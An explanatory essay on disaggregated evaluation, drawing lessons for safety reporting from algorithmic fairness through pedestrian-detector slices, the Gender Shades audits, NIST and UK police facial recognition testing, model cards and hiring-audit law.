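# Disaggregated evaluation: what safety reporting can take from algorithmic fairness

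## What is disaggregated evaluation, and why would safety engineers want it?

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring an AI system's performance separately on defined parts of its test data and reporting each result, rather than one average. It became standard in research on algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated systems treat people justly. This happened through audits such as Gender Shades, which examined commercial face analysis systems, and through model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside a model. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines it as assessing and reporting performance "separately for different groups of people". The paper also cites an older, similar practice in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

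Disaggregated evaluation now covers more than groups of people. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, also apply it to types of task, product lines and segments of users. Engineers who test automated vehicles have arrived at much the same practice from a different starting point. Hüger (2026) proposes a way to test driving systems in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, out of concern that a system may do well on average while nobody has properly examined how it performs with night scenes, distant pedestrians, dense crowds or glare.

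### What an average leaves out

An engineer might test a detector, a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, on 10,000 cases. Most are ordinary, with an adult in full view in daylight. A hundred are dangerous, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked van at night.

| Part of the test set | Cases | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 198 | 2% |
| Dangerous | 100 | 40 | 40% |
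| All | 10,000 | 238 | 2.4% |

The detector misses two in five pedestrians in the dangerous cases, but a reader who sees only the overall result would guess that it misses about one in forty in every case.

Worse, the average barely changes with performance on the dangerous cases. If the detector found all hundred of them, the overall miss rate would drop to 2.0%. If it found none, the rate would rise to 3.0%. Halving the misses among the ordinary cases, with no change to the dangerous ones, would lower the overall rate to 1.4%, a larger gain than fixing the dangerous cases completely. A team that relies on the average will therefore tend to prioritize the ordinary cases, even though the dangerous ones matter more.

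The reason is simple. An overall rate is a weighted sum of the rates of its parts, and each part's weight is its share of the test set:

overall miss rate = (0.99 × 2%) + (0.01 × 40%) = 2.38%

Those shares depend on how the data was collected and may not match how often the system will meet each condition in use. If the same detector were used in a delivery van that works nights, so that a quarter of the pedestrians it meets are dangerous cases, the overall miss rate would be 11.5%. The shares also don't reflect how dangerous each miss is, so a miss in a car park at walking pace counts as much as a miss on a country road at 70 km/h.

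Real test data can be more lopsided than the invented example. Of the 1,000 street images that Hüger drew from a public driving dataset, two showed night scenes and three showed glare, so results at night could barely affect an average over all the images. Hüger also ran the same very small demonstration detector on two selections of 200 images. It missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in a random selection and 87.3% in a selection weighted towards risky conditions, so it scored better on the selection that was meant to be harder. Hüger warns against reading this as robustness, because the risky selection contained more pedestrians and more images in which the detector found at least one person.

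Results that are split into groups can still be misleading if the cases within each group are a skewed sample. Kawano and colleagues show this with people's ratings of chatbot responses. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then estimated average satisfaction for each of 63 domains as if the samples were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the stated margins of uncertainty contained the true value far less often than they should have. Something similar could easily happen in safety testing if engineers label mainly the drives that somebody complained about.

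### Slices and errors

A slice is a named subset of the test data that meets a stated condition, such as pedestrians at night. When the condition is a characteristic of people, such as age or skin tone, the slice is a group. A combined slice has two or more conditions, and fairness researchers call it an intersectional group when all the conditions describe people. A combined slice can also mix characteristics of people with circumstances such as lighting. Barocas and colleagues note that poor lighting degrades face detection more for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, so an evaluator who tests only in good light will not find the gap. They add that researchers were already reporting face recognition results by pose and lighting in the early 2000s. Slicing by circumstance therefore has precedent in the fairness tradition, although that tradition's best-known results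 concern people.

A detector can miss a real pedestrian, which is a false negative, or report a pedestrian where there is none, which is a false positive. The miss rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of real pedestrians. Images without pedestrians don't affect this rate, so a detector can't lower it by being right about thousands of them.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually complete worked example. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers published test results for each slice of the data. On their internal test data, the detector missed 191 of 135,139 pedestrians, or 0.14%. The miss rate was 0.15% for men and 0.13% for women. But in the slice of pedestrians who were only partly in the picture because they were entering or leaving the camera's view, the detector missed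 169 of 778, or 22%. That slice contains about half a percent of the pedestrians but 88% of the misses. Outside it, the detector missed roughly one pedestrian in 6,100.

In the same project, the developers tried to stop the car from braking for things like traffic cones by adding a filter that rejects any input unlike the training images. On a second, independent test set, the filter cut false positives from 990 to 533 but raised false negatives from 4,255 to 7,017, a modest rise in the overall miss rate from 2.1% to 3.5%. The slices show that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved the only adult man in that test set, a construction worker. The number of images in which the system missed him rose from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600. The filter had learned what normal input looks like from three other figures, none of them dressed for road work.

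### The terms that safety engineers add

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Borg and colleagues identify two hazards for an emergency braking system. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for no reason (ghost braking), which can also kill. These correspond roughly to the detector's false negatives and false positives.

Severity is how bad the harm is if the failure leads to an accident. A pedestrian the system fails to detect will probably die if the car hits them at 70 km/h, but probably not at 5 km/h. Exposure is how often the condition occurs in use, so a car in a northern city has high exposure to pedestrians in the dark.

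The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is intended to work, and it determines which slices matter. SMIRK's is deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. With the filter switched on, SMIRK missed 6.4% of the children in the independent test set, but nearly all of those it missed were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range for which the developers make any claim. Within 80 metres, it missed 0.6%.

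A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases have recently gained legal weight. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which are based on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

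Safety engineers were thinking in terms of conditions well before they had machine learning to test. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, works with "hazardous events". Connected Automated Driving's *Hazardous event* (2024), a glossary entry that draws on the standard, defines one as a hazard combined with a specific operational situation. For example, failing to brake is a hazard, which becomes a hazardous event, with a severity and an exposure, when the situation is a child at a crossing in the rain. A miss rate for children at crossings in the rain can be used directly in an analysis of such events, while a miss rate over a whole test set is hard to connect to one because it doesn't describe any particular situation.

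A 22% miss rate for people at the edge of the picture describes only the detector, and does not mean that the car hits 22% of them. SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second, and the detector may miss a pedestrian in one image but find them in the next. When the developers ran 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, the complete system began to brake at the first possible moment in every one and avoided a collision in 23. Engineers can use the miss rate to decide where to look, but they then have to work out whether the misses come in long enough runs, at short enough range, to stop the car from braking in time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the same distinction for aircraft. It treats a performance requirement on a learned model as safety-related if and only if breaking it would cause or contribute to a failure condition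 of the larger system.

### Two different questions

Fairness auditors ask whether a system serves some people worse than others. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which sorts measures from AI ethics research by the harm they address, lists 53 under "quality of service", the harm that arises when systems "disproportionately underperform for certain groups". One group's error rate is therefore of little use to an auditor without another group's to compare it with. However, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that even equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect existing disparities.

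Safety assessors ask whether the risk is acceptable in every condition the system can foreseeably encounter. They can ask this about one slice without comparing it with the others. A car's detector that performs badly at night endangers the person in front of the car, even if it performs equally badly at noon.

A fairness audit and a safety assessment can disagree in either direction. SMIRK's internal results for men and women would give a fairness auditor almost nothing to report, but the slice at the edge of the picture is an obvious safety concern. Conversely, suppose a braking system fails for one man in a million and two women in a million. An auditor should report that women bear twice the risk, but a safety assessor might reasonably accept both figures.

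The law does not draw this contrast so clearly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" that is higher than with a human driver in comparable situations. Read literally, "overall" would let a manufacturer offset a poor record in fog with an excellent one in sunshine. But manufacturers are also expected to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios", and the regulation's definition of operational safety mentions missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight. A manufacturer probably could not produce that documentation without results for each condition.

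Auditors and manufacturers also need their evidence to prove different things. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for disparities, from confirmatory ones, which aim at conclusive evidence and must account for every factor that could affect performance. They say most of the famous fairness evaluations are best understood as exploratory. That is often enough for an auditor, because one badly served group is a finding. A manufacturer with a safety case must support a harder claim, that no foreseeable condition is unacceptably dangerous, and a table of good results supports it only as far as its slices cover the conditions on the road.

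Fairness researchers have years of experience choosing slices, testing them and publishing the results, including embarrassing ones. Safety engineers would need to work out which parts of that practice they can use unchanged and which they would have to replace because they are too closely built around comparisons between people.

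## What did the face analysis audits measure, and what did they change?

In 2017, several companies sold software that labels a photographed face male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the audit that made disaggregated evaluation famous, tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and counted the errors separately for four groups defined by skin type and gender. People often mistakenly cite the results as evidence about face recognition, which is the harder task of establishing whose face it is. Later tests of face recognition also found large differences between groups.

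### Why the auditors needed a new test set

Buolamwini and Gebru looked at two existing face collections on which they could have split results by group, and found that both consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity, contained 500 people, of whom 59.4% were lighter-skinned men and 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. In Adience, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

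A mix like this makes the overall error rate look lower. If IBM's software had kept its error rate for each group but been tested on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been about 5%, instead of the 12.1% the auditors measured. Reporting results by group solves that problem, but the results are still imprecise for groups with few people. IJB-A has only 22 darker-skinned women, so one extra mistake would raise their error rate by 4.5 percentage points.

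The auditors built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose countries with many women in parliament, taking Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin. Politicians were also a practical choice because they are public figures with known names, and governments publish their photographs under permissive licences. Darker-skinned women, the smallest of the four groups, made up 21.3% of the collection, and lighter-skinned men, the largest, made up 30.3%.

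Three annotators labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The scale is coarse at the darker end, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white. The auditors merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly because someone judging skin from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, and used only two categories because the audited products did.

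They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. Skin tone also directly affects what a camera records, and default camera settings are often tuned to expose lighter skin well.

### What the first audit found

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
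| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's software got the gender wrong for about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. None of the three companies' documentation included accuracy figures on an existing benchmark, so customers had no way to anticipate this disparity.

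The Face++ results show why the auditors combined skin type and gender. Nearly all of the software's errors were on women, and most were on darker-skinned women. It did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. Error rates split by skin type alone, 16.5% for darker skin and 4.7% for lighter skin, would have suggested a general weakness with darker faces.

The paper is slightly confusing about what counts as an error. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled female that belong to men. But the numbers of men and women in the benchmark, and the other rates in the paper, suggest that it is instead the share of women whom the software labelled male. On that reading, the error rate for women is the counterpart of a miss rate.

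A more serious worry is that skin type in this benchmark is almost the same thing as continent. Only 3.1% of the European politicians had darker skin, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, so the higher error rates for darker-skinned people might have come from worse photographs. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa on its own, where the portraits were consistent and comparable in resolution to the European ones, and 91 of the 437 politicians had lighter skin. All three systems still had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women: 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's software made no errors on the other South African groups.

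This check makes it unlikely that photo quality explains the whole gap, though the South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The check doesn't establish that skin tone itself causes the errors. The auditors suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training data. An audit like this can find where a system fails before anyone knows why, which justifies a warning but often isn't enough to design a fix.

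The portraits were also easy to analyze, with steady lighting and subjects who faced the camera. The auditors deliberately chose easy images and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

### Did naming the companies work?

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reused the benchmark to see whether public criticism had changed anything. They retested the three companies named in the first audit and added Amazon and Kairos.

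The named companies had cut their overall error rates by between 5.72 and 8.3 percentage points and narrowed the gaps between groups. Microsoft had started at 6.3%, so even the smallest of these cuts would have left it below 0.6%. Darker-skinned women make up about a fifth of the benchmark, so Microsoft's software must by then have mislabelled fewer than 3% of them, compared with 20.8% in the first audit.

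Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66%, and its rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37%. Kairos's rates were 6.60% and 22.50%. Both companies' error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the named companies' products in 2017.

The retest is good evidence that the failure was fixable. One company had nearly eliminated its errors on darker-skinned women, so nobody could still attribute a competitor's error rate of 20% or 30% to the limits of the technology.

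The results are weaker evidence that naming the companies caused the improvement. The companies to be named weren't chosen at random, and they might have been about to release better models anyway. Amazon and Kairos hadn't been measured on the benchmark before, so they might have been improving too, from a worse start. The timing and size of the change would be hard to explain away entirely, but five companies are too few to settle whether naming caused it.

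The second test used the same 1,270 portraits as the first, and the auditors had made them available to anyone. A company could therefore have improved its results by tuning its product to official portraits, without making it much better on a dim snapshot. Amazon and Kairos could also have run the test on their own products once the first paper appeared, but it seems that they either didn't or hadn't yet acted on the results. Safety engineers probably can't count on one manufacturer's published failure to prompt its competitors to check for the same problem.

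### How NIST summarises fifty error rates

A reader can take in the results for four groups at once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit, divides people much more finely, so its results are harder to present clearly. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A false match occurs when the algorithm treats photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to link two photographs of the same person.

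For false matches, NIST works as follows:

1. The algorithm gives every pair of photographs a similarity score. NIST sets one threshold per algorithm, at the level where the algorithm falsely matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs overall.
2. NIST compares good frontal portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. These are the strangers whom an algorithm is most likely to confuse.
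3. It calculates a false match rate for each combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes, which makes 50 rates.
4. It condenses the 50 rates into a few summary measures for each algorithm.

The single threshold in the first step matters because a tester could make the rates look equal by choosing a different threshold for each group, while a passport gate normally applies the same one to everybody.

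The simplest summary is the worst of the 50 rates. NIST also divides the worst rate by the best, and the worst by the mean. Finally it reports the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is zero if all groups have the same rate and rises as the rates spread out. In its usual form, for *n* groups with rates *x*, it is

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of groups) / (2 × n² × mean rate)

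NIST describes it as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, without the 2. Leaving out the 2 doubles every score but doesn't change how the algorithms rank.

These measures can disagree about which system is better. Here are two invented systems with five groups each, and the number of false matches per 100,000 comparisons:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
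| System A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rate | 7 | 5 | B |
| Worst divided by best | 3.5 | 5.0 | A |
| Worst divided by mean | 2.33 | 1.67 | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.27 | 0.32 | A |

System A performs identically for four groups and badly for group 5. System B's performance varies more across groups, but no group fares as badly as group 5 does in A. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off group would choose B, and someone who wants the groups to be as similar as possible overall might choose A.

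The worst-to-best ratio can also get worse when a system improves. If the developers of system B cut the rate for group 1 from 1 to 0.1, no group is worse off, but the ratio rises from 5 to 50. Of the four measures, only the worst rate shows a safety engineer how often the system fails in the slice where it fails most, and that rate depends partly on chance when the slices are small.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the top-performing system in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The article takes the figure from the Federation of American Scientists. The ratio is alarming, but readers can't tell from it alone whether the women's rate was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. An airport would need to know that rate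 before deciding how many staff to put at the gates.

NIST measures false non-matches separately and breaks them down only by region of birth. It compares good portraits with medium-quality photographs from airport immigration desks. This kind of error depends heavily on photography. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that nobody has adjusted for very tall or very short travellers, will raise the error rate for those people. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and one possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from a group. A team that finds a gap therefore needs to know which error is behind it, since better lighting would help with false non-matches but do little for false matches.

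An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, now sets requirements for estimating and reporting how the performance of biometric systems varies across demographic groups. It also covers how testers assign people to groups, including by physical traits such as skin tone.

### From comparing two photographs to searching millions

Small differences in false match rates can become large ones when police search a database. Suppose an algorithm compares a person's photograph with photographs of 10,000 other people from the same group. If the comparisons are independent, a rate of 2 false matches per 100,000 comparisons gives about an 18% chance of at least one false match. At 7 per 100,000, the rate for the unlucky group in system A, the chance is about 50%. NIST warns that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure searches directly.

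The UK has done this for the system its police use. Officers can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from, say, a security camera. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they were running around 25,000 such searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the search software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product.

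The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. It placed these photographs among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It also returns a list of candidates when the person isn't in the database, all of them wrong. A threshold removes the weaker candidates. The next table gives the share of people in the database whom the software found, and the share of searches for absent people that returned at least one wrong candidate.

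| Group | Found at 0.90 | Found at 0.80 | Wrong candidate at 0.85 | at 0.80 | at 0.75 | at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 99.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
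| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no wrong candidates, but it missed 17% of the Black men and only 1% of the Asian men. At 0.80, it found nearly everyone in every group, but it returned wrong candidates far more often for Black women than for any other group. The rate of wrong candidates at 0.80 was also higher for younger people, at 5.2% for those in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. A tester who reported only one threshold or one kind of error could have given very different impressions of the software, depending on which they chose.

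The table also shows that a ratio of error rates can be misleading. When the threshold was lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the rate of wrong candidates rose from 5.5% to 51.0% for Black people and from 0.04% to 11.6% for white people. Half of the searches for absent Black people now returned somebody else, and the difference between the two groups grew from about 5 percentage points to 39. Yet the ratio fell from roughly 140 to 4.4, which would make the software look much fairer. The figure of 140 is also uncertain, because the margin of error for the white rate at 0.80 is as large as the rate itself.

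The Home Office does not give the threshold the police use, but says that at the operational setting the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the groups differ most in how often it returns wrong candidates.

Those errors put people whose custody photographs the police hold at risk, since a wrong candidate could become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who the wrong candidates would be if searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the wrong candidates at the top of the list, and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than bias in the software. That is true of the totals, but the bias is still very visible when they are compared with the arrest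 figures the laboratory used, in which Black women are only about 1% of the people arrested and white men 69%.

The police probably can't use the results to estimate how often wrong candidates turn up in practice. The real database is more than a hundred times as large as the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike, and it won't contain equal numbers from each group. The volunteers' photographs were also sharper than most security camera footage.

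The laboratory's definition of "equitable" also calls for some caution. A system qualifies if the groups don't differ, if the differences aren't statistically significant, or if they make no practical difference to the people concerned. The second condition is easier to meet with fewer volunteers. At 0.90, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men, but the seven-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). A safety assessor would hardly find that result reassuring.

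### What the police did with the results

The Home Office published the findings on 4 December 2025, two years after the government commissioned the work. The department said it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant differences between groups, and had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The police had reissued their training and guidance. National Physical Laboratory (2025) covers the Idemia algorithm that the Home Office chose for a new national service. The laboratory tested it on the same volunteers' photographs, which the Metropolitan Police collected in 2022 for a test of another product. It used them again for National Physical Laboratory (2026), which tested a system that scans live crowds. Reusing the photographs makes the products easier to compare, but any peculiarity of those 401 people will carry over from one test to the next.

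Part of the problem may have been that the Home Office neglected to update its software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the current version was 5.9 and that Cognitec says its upgrades since 5.5 have greatly reduced bias. The laboratory was right to test the version in use, because the vendor's results for the latest version would have been irrelevant to anyone the police searched for with the old one.

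Other reports suggest that measuring the bias was easier than getting people to act on it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces had successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A setting that returns fewer names looks like a loss to an investigator, who mostly doesn't see the harm that the extra names do to other people.

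Officials defended the software throughout by saying that people check its suggestions. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at each candidate, and officers are supposed to find other evidence before they act. The laboratory left these checks out of its test, so its figures are not evidence for or against that defence.

The inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined the checks and reported in November 2026. CaraComp reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That percentage doesn't show how many matches were right. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR, or retrospective facial recognition,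 searches existing images.) Some did too little to corroborate a match, and in a few cases officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred photographs and photographs showing several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

CaraComp adds that the police did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. Without those records, nobody can work out how often the human checks catch a wrong candidate, or whether they do so less often for some groups. The laboratory's error rates by group are therefore still the best evidence available, though they measure only the software.

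The government had already decided that guidance was not enough. A week before the inspectorate published its findings, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of the technology.

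## How did per-group results enter model documentation and law, and how often are they reported?

Outsiders carried out the face analysis audits, using their own test set. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish results by group themselves, in model cards of one or two pages. Two of its nine authors, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, also worked on the audits. The proposal has won wide support, and lawmakers have made parts of it compulsory, but most developers still don't publish results by group.

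### What goes into a model card

A model card has nine sections. The proposal includes a worked example for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer should give | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles to photographs; not for judging emotions |
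| Factors | What might change performance, and which of these the developer tested | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity; tested only age and gender |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at one threshold, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test data, and why the developer chose it | Photographs of celebrities from a public dataset |
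| Training data | The same for the training data, where possible | Other photographs from that dataset |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, safeguards | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps, further tests, advice to users | No results for race or skin type |

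The factors section is the most useful one for safety engineers. Mitchell and colleagues list three kinds of factor: groups of people, instruments and environments. A face detector might do worse with a particular lens or shutter speed, or in low light or humid air.

Developers have to list the factors that could foreseeably affect performance, then those they tested, and explain any difference. The smile detector's developers thought lighting and camera type might matter but had no test photographs labelled with either. Their card therefore lacks the results a safety engineer would look for first, but readers can see that those results are missing.

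In the metrics section of a model card, developers explain why they chose their measures and decision thresholds. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends including several error rates because people disagree about which matters most. The operator of a surveillance system may care most about the people it misses, while the people under surveillance may care more about false alarms.

The quantitative analyses contain the disaggregated results for single factors and for combinations of factors. The smile detector missed more smiles among men than among women. The combined results showed that when the detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

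"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends test data that goes beyond typical use. For a model intended for a workplace where everyone is similar, it suggests one test set that matches the staff and another with people the model may find harder, such as children and the elderly. Developers can write artificial test cases where real ones are scarce. The paper's second example does this for a model that scores comments for toxicity, using template sentences with different identity terms inserted. The model's first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card covering only the first would soon have been out of date.

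Under the proposal, developers should try to state in the ethical considerations section who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. This is close to what a safety engineer does in a hazard analysis. But the proposal doesn't call for connecting each harm to the slice where it would occur, so a reader could find a worrying harm in one section and a worrying error rate in another without learning whether they are related.

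"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading cards any time soon. It supported outside audits as well.

### The precedents came partly from safety

Mitchell and colleagues justified reporting results by group with examples from car safety and medicine. They write that crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics were introduced only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. They also say that drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required separate trial results by group since 1998.

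In both examples, an average had concealed a physical danger to some people, so fairness researchers were borrowing from safety practice when they argued for results by group. The crash-test example is also a warning about relying on tests, because injuries on real roads exposed a problem that even careful reporting on the male dummy would not have revealed.

Another precedent came from electronics, where manufacturers publish datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions. These datasheets don't compare groups of people, and they are probably the closest of these precedents to what safety engineers need.

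The argument for reporting results on combinations of groups, such as Black women, came from discrimination law. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white and worked as secretaries, and the Black people were men who did factory work. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case to show that separate figures for race and gender can look acceptable even when a company excludes Black women.

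### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires results by group for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools. Under Article 13, the instructions that providers give to organisations using a system must cover, where appropriate, its performance for the specific people or groups it is meant for. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation that providers keep for regulators must include the system's accuracy for those groups as well as overall. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

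Article 13 also requires providers to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A provider could apparently meet this requirement by warning that the system works less well in the dark, without giving an error rate. The Act is more explicit about results for groups than for conditions. Road vehicles mostly fall under separate approval rules.

In January 2025, the US FDA issued draft guidance on AI medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers analyse performance by patient characteristics such as age, sex and race, and by clinical site and equipment, with a model card as one way to present the information. Such guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it because they need FDA authorisation to sell most of these devices.

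New York City's rules are much more specific. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The detailed rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

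The auditor first calculates each category's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool puts forward. The next step is to compare that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor must do the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's rule includes an invented example, from which these rows come:

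| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| All Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Under US regulators' four-fifths rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require tools to meet this or any other threshold. In the city's example, only Native American women fall below 0.8, and selecting one more of them would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

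The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 52 people. An auditor could therefore omit the only ratio below 0.8. The published summary must still give the category's selection rate, its number of applicants and the auditor's reason for the omission. A reader could then calculate the missing ratio and see from the small number of applicants how unreliable it is. This is a sensible compromise, and safety engineers could copy it for slices with little data.

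The 2% cutoff is less sensible. In the city's second example, one category contains four of the 168 applicants, or 2.4%, so the auditor must calculate its ratio. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,900. The precision of a rate depends mainly on the number of people in the category, not their share of the total, so a minimum number would have worked better.

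Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge different jobs and even different employers. Such pooling can hide bias even when results are split by group. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If equal numbers of men and women apply for each kind of job, the pooled impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, although the tool is heavily biased in both.

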